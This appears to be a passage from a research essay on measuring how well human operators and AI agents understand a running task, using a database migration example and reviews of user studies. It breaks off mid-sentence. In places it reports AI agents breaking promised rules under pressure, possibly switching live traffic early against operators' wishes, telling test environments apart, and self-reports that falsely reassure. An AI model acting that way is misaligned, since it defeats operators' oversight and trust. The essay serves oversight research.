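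Level 3 covers which futures are likely and how the agent weighs competing goals. The operator and the agent could agree on every fact about the stall and still want different things, since the operator might rather open late than lose a record, and the agent might rather open on time. Lou and colleagues also include whether the rules governing the agent will stay the same, such as whether it will still need permission next week. This is a lot to put in one level, and they leave the measurement of all three as a list of research questions. They suggest that routine tasks may tolerate a temporary misunderstanding, while in complex or open-ended tasks a small misunderstanding may grow.

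Explainable AI is the study of how to make AI systems understandable to their users. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) sorts explanations into three levels according to what the user needs to know. Level 1 explanations cover what the system did or is doing, Level 2 why, and Level 3 what it would do next or under other conditions. Level 3 includes reasoning forwards ("What would the agent do if the deadline moved to noon?") and backwards ("What would have to change for the agent to wait?"). An operator who wants to prevent the early switch needs the answer to the backward question. Sanneman and Shah also propose testing whether explanations work by asking users SAGAT-style questions about the system's behaviour.

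*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), the oldest of the three accounts, comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. It defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning, and it uses three levels to describe what the interface should display.

| Level | Lou and colleagues | Sanneman and Shah | Chen and colleagues |
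|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes of course and hard-to-undo commitments | What the agent did or is doing | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions |
| 2 | How it has divided up the task, and whether that still serves the goals | Why it acted, and what this means for its goals | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered |
| 3 | Likely futures, trade-offs between goals, and whether the agent's rules will last | What it would do next or under other conditions | Predicted results, chance of success and uncertainty |

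All three agree that an operator needs to know more than what the agent is doing, but they put some of the same facts at different levels. Chen and colleagues put the agent's plan at Level 1, because the interface can display it. SAFE-AI puts a plan that the agent is carrying out at Level 3, because it shows the user what will happen next. For Lou and colleagues, how the agent has broken the job into parts is Level 2. A finding that operators are "good at Level 1" could therefore mean different things in different studies, which is another reason to report scores for each question.

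The accounts also describe different things. Chen and colleagues' model helps designers decide what to put on the screen, but an operator could miss everything displayed there. Only questions to the operator can show what they took in.

### Does an operator need every level?

Endsley's levels build on each other, but Chen and colleagues argue that an interface can sometimes leave one out. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted result to decide whether to intervene. For example, if the agent proposes to switch traffic at four o'clock and predicts that 20,000 customers will find their accounts missing, the operator can stop the switch without asking for the agent's reasons.

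A follow-up by the same research group, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), reviews experiments based on the model. In one, people watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Everyone used four versions of the display. The simplest gave basic information, and each of the others added one more item: the robot's main reason for acting, then its predictions, then its uncertainty. Answers to SAGAT-style questions showed no difference in Level 1 awareness between the displays. People predicted the robot's future state best when they could see its predictions, and they also understood its reasoning better than with the display that added only its reasons. Adding uncertainty gave no further benefit. Information meant to support one level of awareness therefore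 seems to help operators with other levels too.

More information can also do harm. In another experiment, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy. Giving a reason, such as dense fog ahead, made people less complacent and improved their choices when they knew little about the alternative route. Also showing the information's age ("1 hour") removed the benefit, perhaps because people weren't sure what to make of it. When people had information about both routes, giving reasons no longer helped overall, and people prone to complacency did worse than others. A company should therefore test its operators with the actual display.

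An experiment with a self-driving car makes a stronger case for keeping Level 2. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, modified the car's planner so that it chose between possible paths using concepts people can understand, such as "close to cyclist", and showed the driver the probability of each concept. On a private track, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the displayed probability for the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. The planner had no input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked each time. A driver who knew what the car was doing and correctly predicted that it would stop would still have been badly wrong about how safe it was. The driver in the experiment noticed the low reading and began to engage self-driving at lower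 speeds.

Kenny, Shah and colleagues then tested SAGAT-style questions on 100 people online. Participants watched recordings from public roads and answered questions about the car's inputs (perception), why it was acting as it did (comprehension), and what it would do if something changed (projection). One group saw the explanations, and a control group saw information about the car's motion. In surprising situations, the group with explanations did better by 1.29 standard deviations on perception, 1.00 on comprehension and 0.61 on projection. In unsurprising situations, the groups did not differ significantly. Part of the gain on perception may have come from the display nearly giving the answer. The gain was smallest on projection, which the migration operator needs most, and the participants had nothing to supervise.

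### Six questions for the migration

It is hard to check an explanation of why an agent did something. Kenny and colleagues used a good method, which was to remove the suspected cause and see whether the behavior changed. Their car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver assumed that the cone was the cause, but the display suggested that the planner had detected a stopped vehicle where there was none. When they took the cone away, the car still stopped in the same place, so the cone wasn't the cause.

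A tester can do something similar with an agent by restarting copies of it from a saved state in a test environment. If copies restarted without the stall still split the records into batches, the stall probably wasn't the reason for the split. Agents don't always act the same way twice, so the tester needs to run several copies with the stall and several without.

Suppose the copy stalls at one o'clock in a rehearsal and the agent splits the remaining records into batches. The tester freezes the rehearsal at two. At that point 40,000 records are still missing, they are arriving at 5,000 an hour, and the business opens at eight.

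| Level | Question | How the tester establishes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the agent changed how it is moving the records since midnight? | Compares the commands in the servers' logs before and after midnight |
| 1 | Has it done anything that would take more than ten minutes to undo? | Has a database engineer try to undo each step on a duplicate of the servers |
| 2 | Which parts of the job must finish before traffic can safely move? | Has the engineer list the running jobs and trace which records customers will need |
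| 2 | Did the agent split the records into batches because the copy stalled? | Restarts copies from before the split, with and without the stall |
| 3 | If nobody intervenes and records keep arriving at this rate, will they all be there by eight? | Divides the missing records by the rate |
| 3 | If nobody intervenes, what is the chance that the agent will switch traffic before all the records arrive? | Restarts copies from the moment of the freeze and counts how many do |

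None of these answers relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Most of the questions also still work if the plan changes. The question about batches is the only one that someone has to write during the rehearsal, after the agent has acted. A tester could prepare a general version beforehand ("What caused the agent's last change of method?") and fill in the possible answers then.

The deadline question has a fixed answer. At 5,000 an hour, 40,000 records take eight hours, so the last will arrive at ten, two hours late. An operator who gets this right but thinks an early switch is very unlikely understands the migration but has misjudged the agent. Another might get the deadline wrong but expect an early switch, and may be relying on experience of this agent and not have followed tonight's figures. The two would get similar total scores.

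Asking the operator directly about an early switch may suggest the possibility to them, a problem Sarter and Woods raised about probes in general. The tester can make this less likely by listing several possibilities (waiting, asking for instructions, switching early, going back to the old server) and having the operator divide 100% among them.

### When the agent has not decided yet

At two o'clock there may be no fact about whether the agent will switch early, because it has not yet decided. Even if "switch at four" is in its written plan, it may revise the plan at three. Scoring the operator's "yes" or "no" against what happens would therefore partly reward luck, so it is better to ask for a probability.

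A common way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the operator gives a 70% chance that the agent will switch early and it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 either way.

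Exaggerating or hedging doesn't pay under this rule. If the true chance is *q* and the operator states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is the operator's error, which is zero when the stated probability equals the true one. The second term comes from the agent's own unpredictability, which awareness cannot remove. If the agent switches early on half of such nights, even a perfectly informed operator will score 0.25 on average.

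Scoring against outcomes is slow, however. If the true chance is 70%, an operator who always says so will average 0.21, while one who always says 50% will average 0.25. Chance makes the gap between their scores vary widely from night to night. The average gap therefore takes about 84 nights to reach twice its standard error, and the agent will probably have had an update by then.

Intervening can also distort an operator's score. An operator who predicts a 70% chance of an early switch may sensibly stop the agent, so the switch never happens and the score is 0.49. This will happen more often to operators with better foresight.

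Resumed copies help with both problems. If the tester restarts 20 copies from the freeze and 14 of them switch early, the estimated chance is 70%, and the tester can score the operator directly on (*p* − *q*)². After a single freeze, the operator who said 70% gets 0 and the one who said 50% gets 0.04. The estimate has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so 20 copies are too few to show whether an operator who says 70% is more accurate than one who says 60%. The method also assumes that the copies behave as the original would have, which may not be true if they can tell that they are in a test environment.

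### Asking about the agent and its surroundings together

Four of the six questions are mainly about the agent and two are mainly about the records. Tests need both kinds because a display that helps people follow the agent may distract them from everything else. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, tested for this with 30 people and a robot dog in a cluttered room laid out like a search-and-rescue site. The robot went ahead to find the tables where the person was needed, and the person followed to do a word search at each one. Half the participants wore augmented-reality glasses that showed the robot's position and route overlaid on their view of the room, along with a small map. The other half had the same information on a phone.

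The researchers froze the task three times. Each time, they asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings, one for each level of situation awareness. The first freeze came just after a remote-control car drove out from behind a table. Participants had to say which way the car was moving, whether it was heading towards their path, and whether it would cross in front of them or behind. They also had to say where the robot was, whether it was getting closer, and whether it could hit them if they stood still.

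The glasses helped people perceive the robot but did not reliably improve their comprehension or projection of it, or their awareness of the surroundings at any level. The evidence for the perception benefit is modest, because only one of the three perception questions about the robot showed a significant difference. On that question, which asked about the robot's position at the first freeze, 13 of 15 people answered correctly with the glasses and 7 of 15 with the phone.

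Eye tracking suggests why the glasses didn't improve people's awareness of their surroundings. People with the glasses looked at the map 35% of the time, compared with 65% for people with the phone, but they spent the difference looking at the virtual arrows and markers. Both groups looked at the physical room about 30% of the time. If Qu and colleagues had asked only about the robot, the glasses would have seemed a plain improvement. The company could similarly overrate a new screen that displays the agent's plan if it never asks whether the operator has noticed customers' error reports.

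A researcher steered the robot by hand along a set route and schedule, so that it would be in the right place at each freeze. The question "Which region of the room will the robot go to next?" therefore had a correct answer before the participant arrived, and the researchers could mark the answer to every projection question right or wrong. If the robot had chosen its own route, they would have had to ask for probabilities.

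## How well people follow and predict today's AI agents

Experiments with AI agents built on language models mostly use simpler tests than SAGAT. Researchers plant a mistake in the agent's work and see whether a person catches it, ask the person to explain the finished work, or have the person guess what a model will answer next. Catching a mistake takes Level 1 and Level 2 awareness, explaining the work takes Level 2, and guessing the next answer takes Level 3. Many of the participants are programmers, partly because testers can check code by running it.

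### Mistakes that raise no alarm

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to help. The researchers controlled the agent's first code for each task, which was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the last two the defect made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

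Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The visible failures have no comparable rate because participants could not move on until the checks passed.

In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of each member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Similarly, a row count would not show the database operator that some phone numbers were blank. The operator would have to think to look some up.

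The researchers traced how far each attempt got, which makes it possible to sort the 43 failures:

| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as asking the agent to look over its work | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not the real one | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant | 5 |
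| Understood the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the failures, the participant never had the revealing evidence on the screen. A Level 2 problem probably caused these apparent Level 1 failures, since a person who doesn't know which requirement is at risk doesn't know where to look. Five more were straightforward Level 2 failures. The last four were not failures of awareness, so 39% slightly understates how often people noticed.

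Most participants did not suspect a problem. In 34 of the 43 failures (not the same 34), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants caught 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in a task where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back, so the 39% shouldn't be taken as a general rate. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this carries over to the migration, the company should choose an operator who knows databases over one who merely uses agents a lot.

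After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did extra checks in about nine tasks out of ten both before and after seeing the results, but afterwards their checks were better targeted and they understood what they found better. Some of the improvement may have come from suspicion that wouldn't arise at work. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

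A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, an operator who sees an error message and then three hours of clean progress might miss a silent defect that follows.

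The researchers also recorded gaze, heart rate, breathing and keystrokes. Neither gaze nor the heart and breathing measures reliably showed who would catch a defect. Time spent on the task was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%). Steady typing could therefore be a sign that an operator is paying less attention.

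### A display that reassures

If people miss mistakes because they look in the wrong place, a better display might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to build one for Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. They ran three studies of 12 people each.

In the first, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only half of the participants whose agent did this noticed.

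The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. They had understood the plan but missed a fault in how the agent carried it out.

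In the final study, the researchers tested a new display that combined the list of requirements with links to the agent's detailed record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, four with the old display and four with the new one. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display (72.9%) and 37 of 48 with the new one (77.1%).

That small gain of two correct judgements came from good answers that participants had rejected with the old display and accepted with the new one. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of answer are consistent only if they caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with both displays.

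Participants seemed to find mistakes faster, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271, but the confidence interval for this effect includes zero. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence in that judgement rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. This result is also uncertain, because there were so few participants and its interval only just excludes zero.

A likely reason for the false confidence is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent counted as met. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent was wrong. An operator's screen could create the same false confidence by showing a tick beside "records verified" based only on the agent's own report.

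Watching the agent live, instead of reviewing its work afterwards, also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example by making consent to advertising look like a necessary step. Supervision helped avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load. This is a Level 1 problem, much like the one Qu and colleagues found with augmented-reality glasses.

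### Working code that its developer cannot explain

People can also accept correct work without understanding it. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), sixteen developers used a coding agent to make three changes to a project, each building on the one before, with 15 minutes per change. Every change passed the automatic tests. The developers then answered questions about how their new features worked. The median score was 6.0 out of 16 for those who had a visual map of the project and 5.5 for those who had only a chat window.

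These scores are low considering that participants could still look through the project while they answered, as in SPAM but not SAGAT. Someone who knew where to look could have found many of the answers.

The map seems to have changed what people understood but not how much they understood overall. Both groups earned 44 points in total on the main questions. The group with the map earned 37 of those points for knowing how parts of the project relate to each other, compared with 27 for the group without it. The group without the map did better on exactly where the code was. These differences don't show up in the total score, and they could be due to chance because each group had only eight people.

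In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) asked ten experienced developers to use the coding agent GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. Afterwards the developers explained their process and how their solution worked. Three AI models graded the explanations. They compared each developer's account of the solution with the code that developer had submitted, not with an ideal answer. One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer scored 0 out of 14 for understanding, saying, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another developer scored 10, though their code passed only 31 tests.

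The other eight were either above the median on both measures or in the lower half on both. So performance and understanding usually went together in this small group, but a company can't infer one from the other for a particular person. Developers with low understanding scores asked the agent to check its own work in 22% of their prompts, compared with 15% for the rest. Qiao and colleagues don't claim that one caused the other.

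Neither experiment had a group that wrote the code by hand, so the results don't show how much of the poor understanding is due to the agent. People who had 15 minutes to change an unfamiliar project might have understood it poorly even without an agent. The results do show that passing tests is weak evidence of Level 2 awareness. That matters most when something changes, because a developer who doesn't know how the parts depend on each other will struggle to foresee what the agent's next change might break.

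### Predicting a model's next answer

Projection is harder to test, since the researcher needs to know what the model would do. One method, counterfactual simulatability, gets round this by running the model. A person sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of the question. The researcher puts the altered question to the model and compares. To find out whether an explanation is useful, the researcher measures

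gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The person has to predict what the model will say, which may differ from the truth. If the model wrongly says that some birds don't have feathers, anyone who predicted that it would say all birds have feathers was wrong. The method counts an explanation as useful if it helps people predict the model's answers, even if it doesn't faithfully describe what went on inside the model.

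Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations help people predict its answers. The study used 28 participants and 50 yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered, each with seven altered versions. Participants predicted the answers first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them. With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

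The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.026, which is larger than the difference. The results are therefore compatible with explanations not helping at all. The rise in confidence is large by comparison, but some of it may come from seeing the questions a second time, because the explanations always came in the later phase.

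How well people did depended heavily on how the question had changed:

| Change to the question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Background assumption reversed | 0.36 | 0.40 |

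For example, a follow-up to "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" could reverse an assumption by asking whether the president would visit if France had a president and no king. People predicted the model's answers to such questions less accurately than a coin toss would. Their written comments suggest that they often assumed the model would answer as it had before, and that an explanation didn't help if it left out the changed condition. If supervising an agent is similar, operators will predict its behavior well on ordinary nights and badly when something unusual happens, such as a stalled copy.

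Explanations sometimes misled people. In one explanation, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail that led someone to a wrong prediction.

They also had AI models make the same kind of predictions. These AI judges gained 15 to 32 percentage points on average from explanations, far more than people did. But on the questions that people also answered, the AI judge agreed with the human prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both guessed at random. A company that tested its agent's explanations on another AI model could therefore conclude that the explanations work well even if they do little to help its operators.

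GPT-4 is several generations old, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3, the other models whose explanations the AI judges used, are also well behind current models. Newer models might be easier to predict on questions like these because they make fewer mistakes, so a person who knows the right answer can give it as their prediction. That advantage mostly disappears when a task has no single right answer, as with the choice between a missed deadline and missing records.

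An agent that works in many steps is also harder to predict than a model that answers one question. Someone who predicts each yes/no choice with 63.4% accuracy has about a 10% chance of getting five independent choices right (0.634⁵ ≈ 0.10). But the operator doesn't need to predict every step to anticipate an early switch, because many routes could lead to one. The operator only needs to foresee that the agent will probably take one of those routes.

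The same method could work for the migration. A tester could show operators what the agent did when the copy stalled with seven hours to spare, ask what it would do with two hours to spare, and check their predictions by restarting copies of the agent under those conditions. The experiments with coding and browsing agents did not test predictions like these. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people judge finished runs, while Chou's and Qiao's teams tested what people understood about existing code. The longest session in these experiments lasted a little over two hours. They don't show whether an operator can predict a running agent's next move, or how accurate the operator's understanding of the agent stays over a night.

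### Feeling aware and being aware

A person's confidence can mislead because it is too high on average, or because it is about the same whether they are right or wrong. The second problem is worse for an operator, because people tend to use their own doubts to decide what to recheck.

| Study and condition | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
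| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects before feedback | 4.30 | 4.12 | 1–5 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects after feedback | 4.22 | 3.94 | 1–5 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, accepted answers, old display | 5.05 | 3.64 | 1–7 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, accepted answers, new display | 4.71 | 4.82 | 1–7 |

With the old display, people were noticeably less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so rechecking only their least confident decisions would have caught a good share of the mistakes. With the new display this difference disappeared, and rechecking those decisions would have worked no better than rechecking a random selection. The numbers are small, but this is arguably a more serious drawback of the new display than the rise in average confidence. A test that recorded only speed and accuracy would not have shown this.

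Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants in the silent-defect experiment caught one defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings didn't help compare one person with another, so a tester should compare an operator's answer with that operator's usual answers. However, people gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have raised them.

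People are not overconfident about everything. The developers who took the comprehension test rated their confidence in their answers at around 5 out of 10 and their understanding of the project at about the middle of the scale, which is roughly in line with their scores. The developer who scored 0 for understanding also said so openly. It seems that people can know they don't understand the code and still feel sure that it works, perhaps because they think passing tests are enough evidence. If so, testers should ask operators specific questions, such as how the agent checked the phone numbers, because operators can answer "Are you happy with the copy?" just by looking at the green ticks.

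### When it makes sense not to check

One good objection to treating all of this as failure is that people give a job to an agent to avoid doing it themselves. Checking every record by hand could take an operator as much work as copying them. The silent-defect paper itself argues that people should check closely when the evidence is weak but don't need to be vigilant all the time.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and concluded that they aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some of that oversight happens before the agent starts, when developers restrict what it can do or plan the work with it. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, found in online discussions that developers put much of their effort into planning, or hand some of the supervision to other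 agents. An operator who has removed the agent's permission to switch traffic has less need to predict whether it will try, so a low score on a probe that asks for this prediction would mean very little.

A rough calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Suppose a job has a probability *p* of containing a hidden defect, a check finds such a defect with probability *d*, and a defect that gets through costs *L* minutes of work. Then a check that takes *c* minutes pays for itself if

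*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If one job in ten has a defect and a 15-minute check finds 39% of defects, the check is worth doing when missing a defect would be worse than losing about six and a half hours. A few misspelt street names probably don't justify it, but thousands of missing accounts do. A better-aimed check that found 78% of defects in the same time would halve the threshold. With the 39% check, about 6% of the jobs the operator approves would still contain a defect, assuming the operator never rejects a good one.

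So ignoring some things is rational if people can tell which things to ignore. The best evidence on how they choose is in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September on how often they approve, without looking closely, an agent's requests to act, such as running a command or opening a file.

Some of the answers fit the idea that developers choose sensibly which actions to review closely. Only 21% often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. Other answers fit that idea badly, since developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice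 involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents.

People who reviewed code closely were only slightly more careful with actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else. The levels of situation awareness help explain this. Reviewing finished code mainly requires comprehension, while approving an action requires predicting its effects, so skill or diligence at one doesn't guarantee the other.

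Wu and colleagues do not count these approvals as mistakes, since quickly approving a familiar, harmless command is reasonable. Developers may also approve quickly because they plan to watch the agent and interrupt it, as 57% said they do. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. That could also be reasonable, but a survey can't measure how often it turns out badly.

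The experiments give more reason to doubt people's judgment of when they have checked enough. Passing tests, sensible-looking steps and a feeling of confidence all led people to accept faulty work. The operator has better grounds for choosing what to watch, because whatever method the agent uses, a failed batch of records can be copied again, while a switch of live traffic is hard to reverse. An operator could reasonably let the batches run unwatched and insist on approving the switch, after personally looking up a few customers' records.

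## How an agent's perception and comprehension are measured

A tester needs to know what both the operator and the agent have registered to tell whether they understand the stall in the same way. Lou and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly judged human–AI teams by measuring the people in them. This mattered less with simpler systems, whose outputs gave a fair indication of any misunderstanding. But an agent can write a sensible status report while misunderstanding the task.

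### What counts as awareness in an agent

Lou and colleagues define an agent's Level 1 awareness as the cues it has encoded. In the migration, these include the operator's instructions and the record count. Level 2 is the agent's internal model, including how it has divided up the job and any inference it has made about whether the company cares more about the deadline or the records. Level 3 is its forecasts, and testing them takes different methods.

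To count as aware of the stall, the agent must encode the cue and be able to act differently because of the stall. The server's log also stores the record count, but that does not make the log aware.

These measures test how an agent processes information, not whether it experiences anything. By this standard, even a thermostat is aware of one fact, because it registers the temperature and acts on it. Tests of human awareness don't measure experience either. SAGAT records whether a pilot knows that a fuel pump is on, not what knowing it feels like. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) similarly uses "beliefs" for information that can be decoded from a language model, and adds that these need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense.

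The objection is stronger against the claim that an agent with good scores understands the migration as a person would. An operator who knows that records are missing can usually work out that some customers won't be able to log in. An agent may report the missing records without drawing that conclusion, so a tester has to check for both.

There are four main ways to test an agent's awareness:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
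|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | A question at a chosen moment | An answer to check against the facts | The answer may not reflect what drives the agent's actions |
| Structured record | A form that the agent fills in as it works | Its stated inputs, inferred intent and assumptions | The agent may leave things out |
| Cue change | The same situation twice, with one fact altered | A difference in behaviour, or none | It doesn't show what the agent took the fact to mean |
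| Internal states | Numbers from inside the model | An estimate of what the model has encoded | The model may not use what it has encoded |

### Questions about a fixed text or video

SA-Bench (Tang, Chu and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models*) was an early attempt to test language models on Endsley's levels. About half of its 1,966 questions gave the model technical data on ships and asked how well the ships would perform in a given situation. The rest gave it news articles and asked what would happen next. People scored 85.6, and GPT-4o, the best model, scored 67.5. GPT-4o came fairly close to people on questions about a single ship, but scored only about half as high as they did on questions about whether several ships could work together.

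These scores are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is several generations old. SA-Bench combines Levels 1 and 2, so a wrong answer from any model could mean that it overlooked a figure or misjudged what the figure implied. All the questions are multiple choice, so the model never has to work out for itself what matters.

The larger problem is that nothing changes while the model answers. It gets all the text at once, so it doesn't have to notice that a number has stopped rising, decide when to look again, or discard a figure that was right an hour ago. A model could score perfectly on a log of the migration and still miss the stall as an agent, because it might never run the command that would reveal the stall.

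*SAW-Bench* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing awareness of a changing situation. The team recorded 786 first-person videos with smart glasses and wrote 2,071 multiple-choice questions about them. The questions ask, for example, where the wearer ended up relative to the starting point, what shape the route had, or what had changed in a room. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 53.9% correctly, compared with 91.6% for two graduate students and 27.5% expected from random guessing. If the scores are rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100, the model gets about 36 and the students about 88.

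Models tested on SAW-Bench often mistook a turn of the head for a change of direction, sometimes concluding that a path had curved when the person had walked straight ahead while looking around. SA-Bench could not have detected this failure to keep track of one's own position as the view changes. However, SAW-Bench uses finished recordings, so the model cannot choose where to look or affect what happens next.

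### Questioning a copy of the agent

A tester can restart copies of an agent to see what it would do next, and can also question them. Between steps, the working state of an agent built on a language model is largely text: its instructions, the commands it has run and the results it has read. The tester can save this text and the state of the servers, then start a copy from them elsewhere, while the original continues without seeing the questions.

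Questioning a copy of the agent avoids several difficulties of testing people. The freeze doesn't delay the migration, and the questions can't alert the original agent to something it had overlooked, a concern Sarter and Woods raised about probes. The tester can also put each question to a fresh copy, so one question gives no hint about the next.

To make good copies, *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, saves the environment, the history visible to the agent, the task and the tool settings. Before a copy may act, the researchers check the restored environment against recorded tool outputs, database values or digital fingerprints of the data. In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, saving took about four seconds on average and restoring about ten.

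However, RippleCP's saved states leave out running processes and open tool sessions. If the migration's copying job was still running at the freeze, the saved state would include the half-filled database but not the job that was filling it. The copied agent would then be in a different situation from the original, and its answers might be correct for its own situation but not for the original's.

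The copy also has to be unable to affect real systems. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. If someone restores the agent from a point before the purchase, it may authorise the same purchase again. Similarly, a copy of the migration agent with access to the live servers could switch real customers to the new database when the tester only meant to interview it. The copy therefore needs a test environment, but it may be able to tell that it is in one, which is a separate problem.

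The main problem is that even a perfect copy's answer may not reflect what was driving the original. The copy can usually reread its whole history before it answers, so the test is more like SPAM, where the displays stay on, than SAGAT, where they are blanked. For an agent, blanking the displays would mean deleting the history, which would remove most of its memory of the job. A correct answer therefore shows that the agent can find a fact when asked, but not that the fact was affecting its decisions beforehand.

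*SEAM* (2026) tested this with agents that make bookings on websites. The researchers copied each agent at the last step before it confirmed a booking. One copy continued without interruption, while the other first had to answer whether to submit the booking or stop. In some tasks, the agent had come across a fact that meant confirming would do harm.

When that fact was on the current page, agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of the harmful tasks, and the question reduced harmful bookings by 17 to 27 percentage points. When agents had read the fact several steps earlier in an email, they answered "stop" in only 2–14% of cases, and the question made almost no difference. So asking a question can lead an agent to use a fact that would not otherwise have affected its decision, but mainly when the fact is in plain view. Testers therefore can't assume that a questioned copy of an agent acts as the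 original would have.

Questions about an agent's commitments are even less informative. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked three models beforehand whether they would comply with the rules. Every answer was a strong promise, at least 4 on a 5-point scale. Under pressure, the models then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Since every run began with the same promise, the promise could not help predict in which runs the models would break the rules.

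### Asking for a written record

Instead of interrupting the agent, a tester can have it fill in a form as it works. Lou and colleagues suggest designing agents to produce structured summaries of the inputs they have attended to and the intent they have inferred. In the migration, the agent's record at two o'clock might read:

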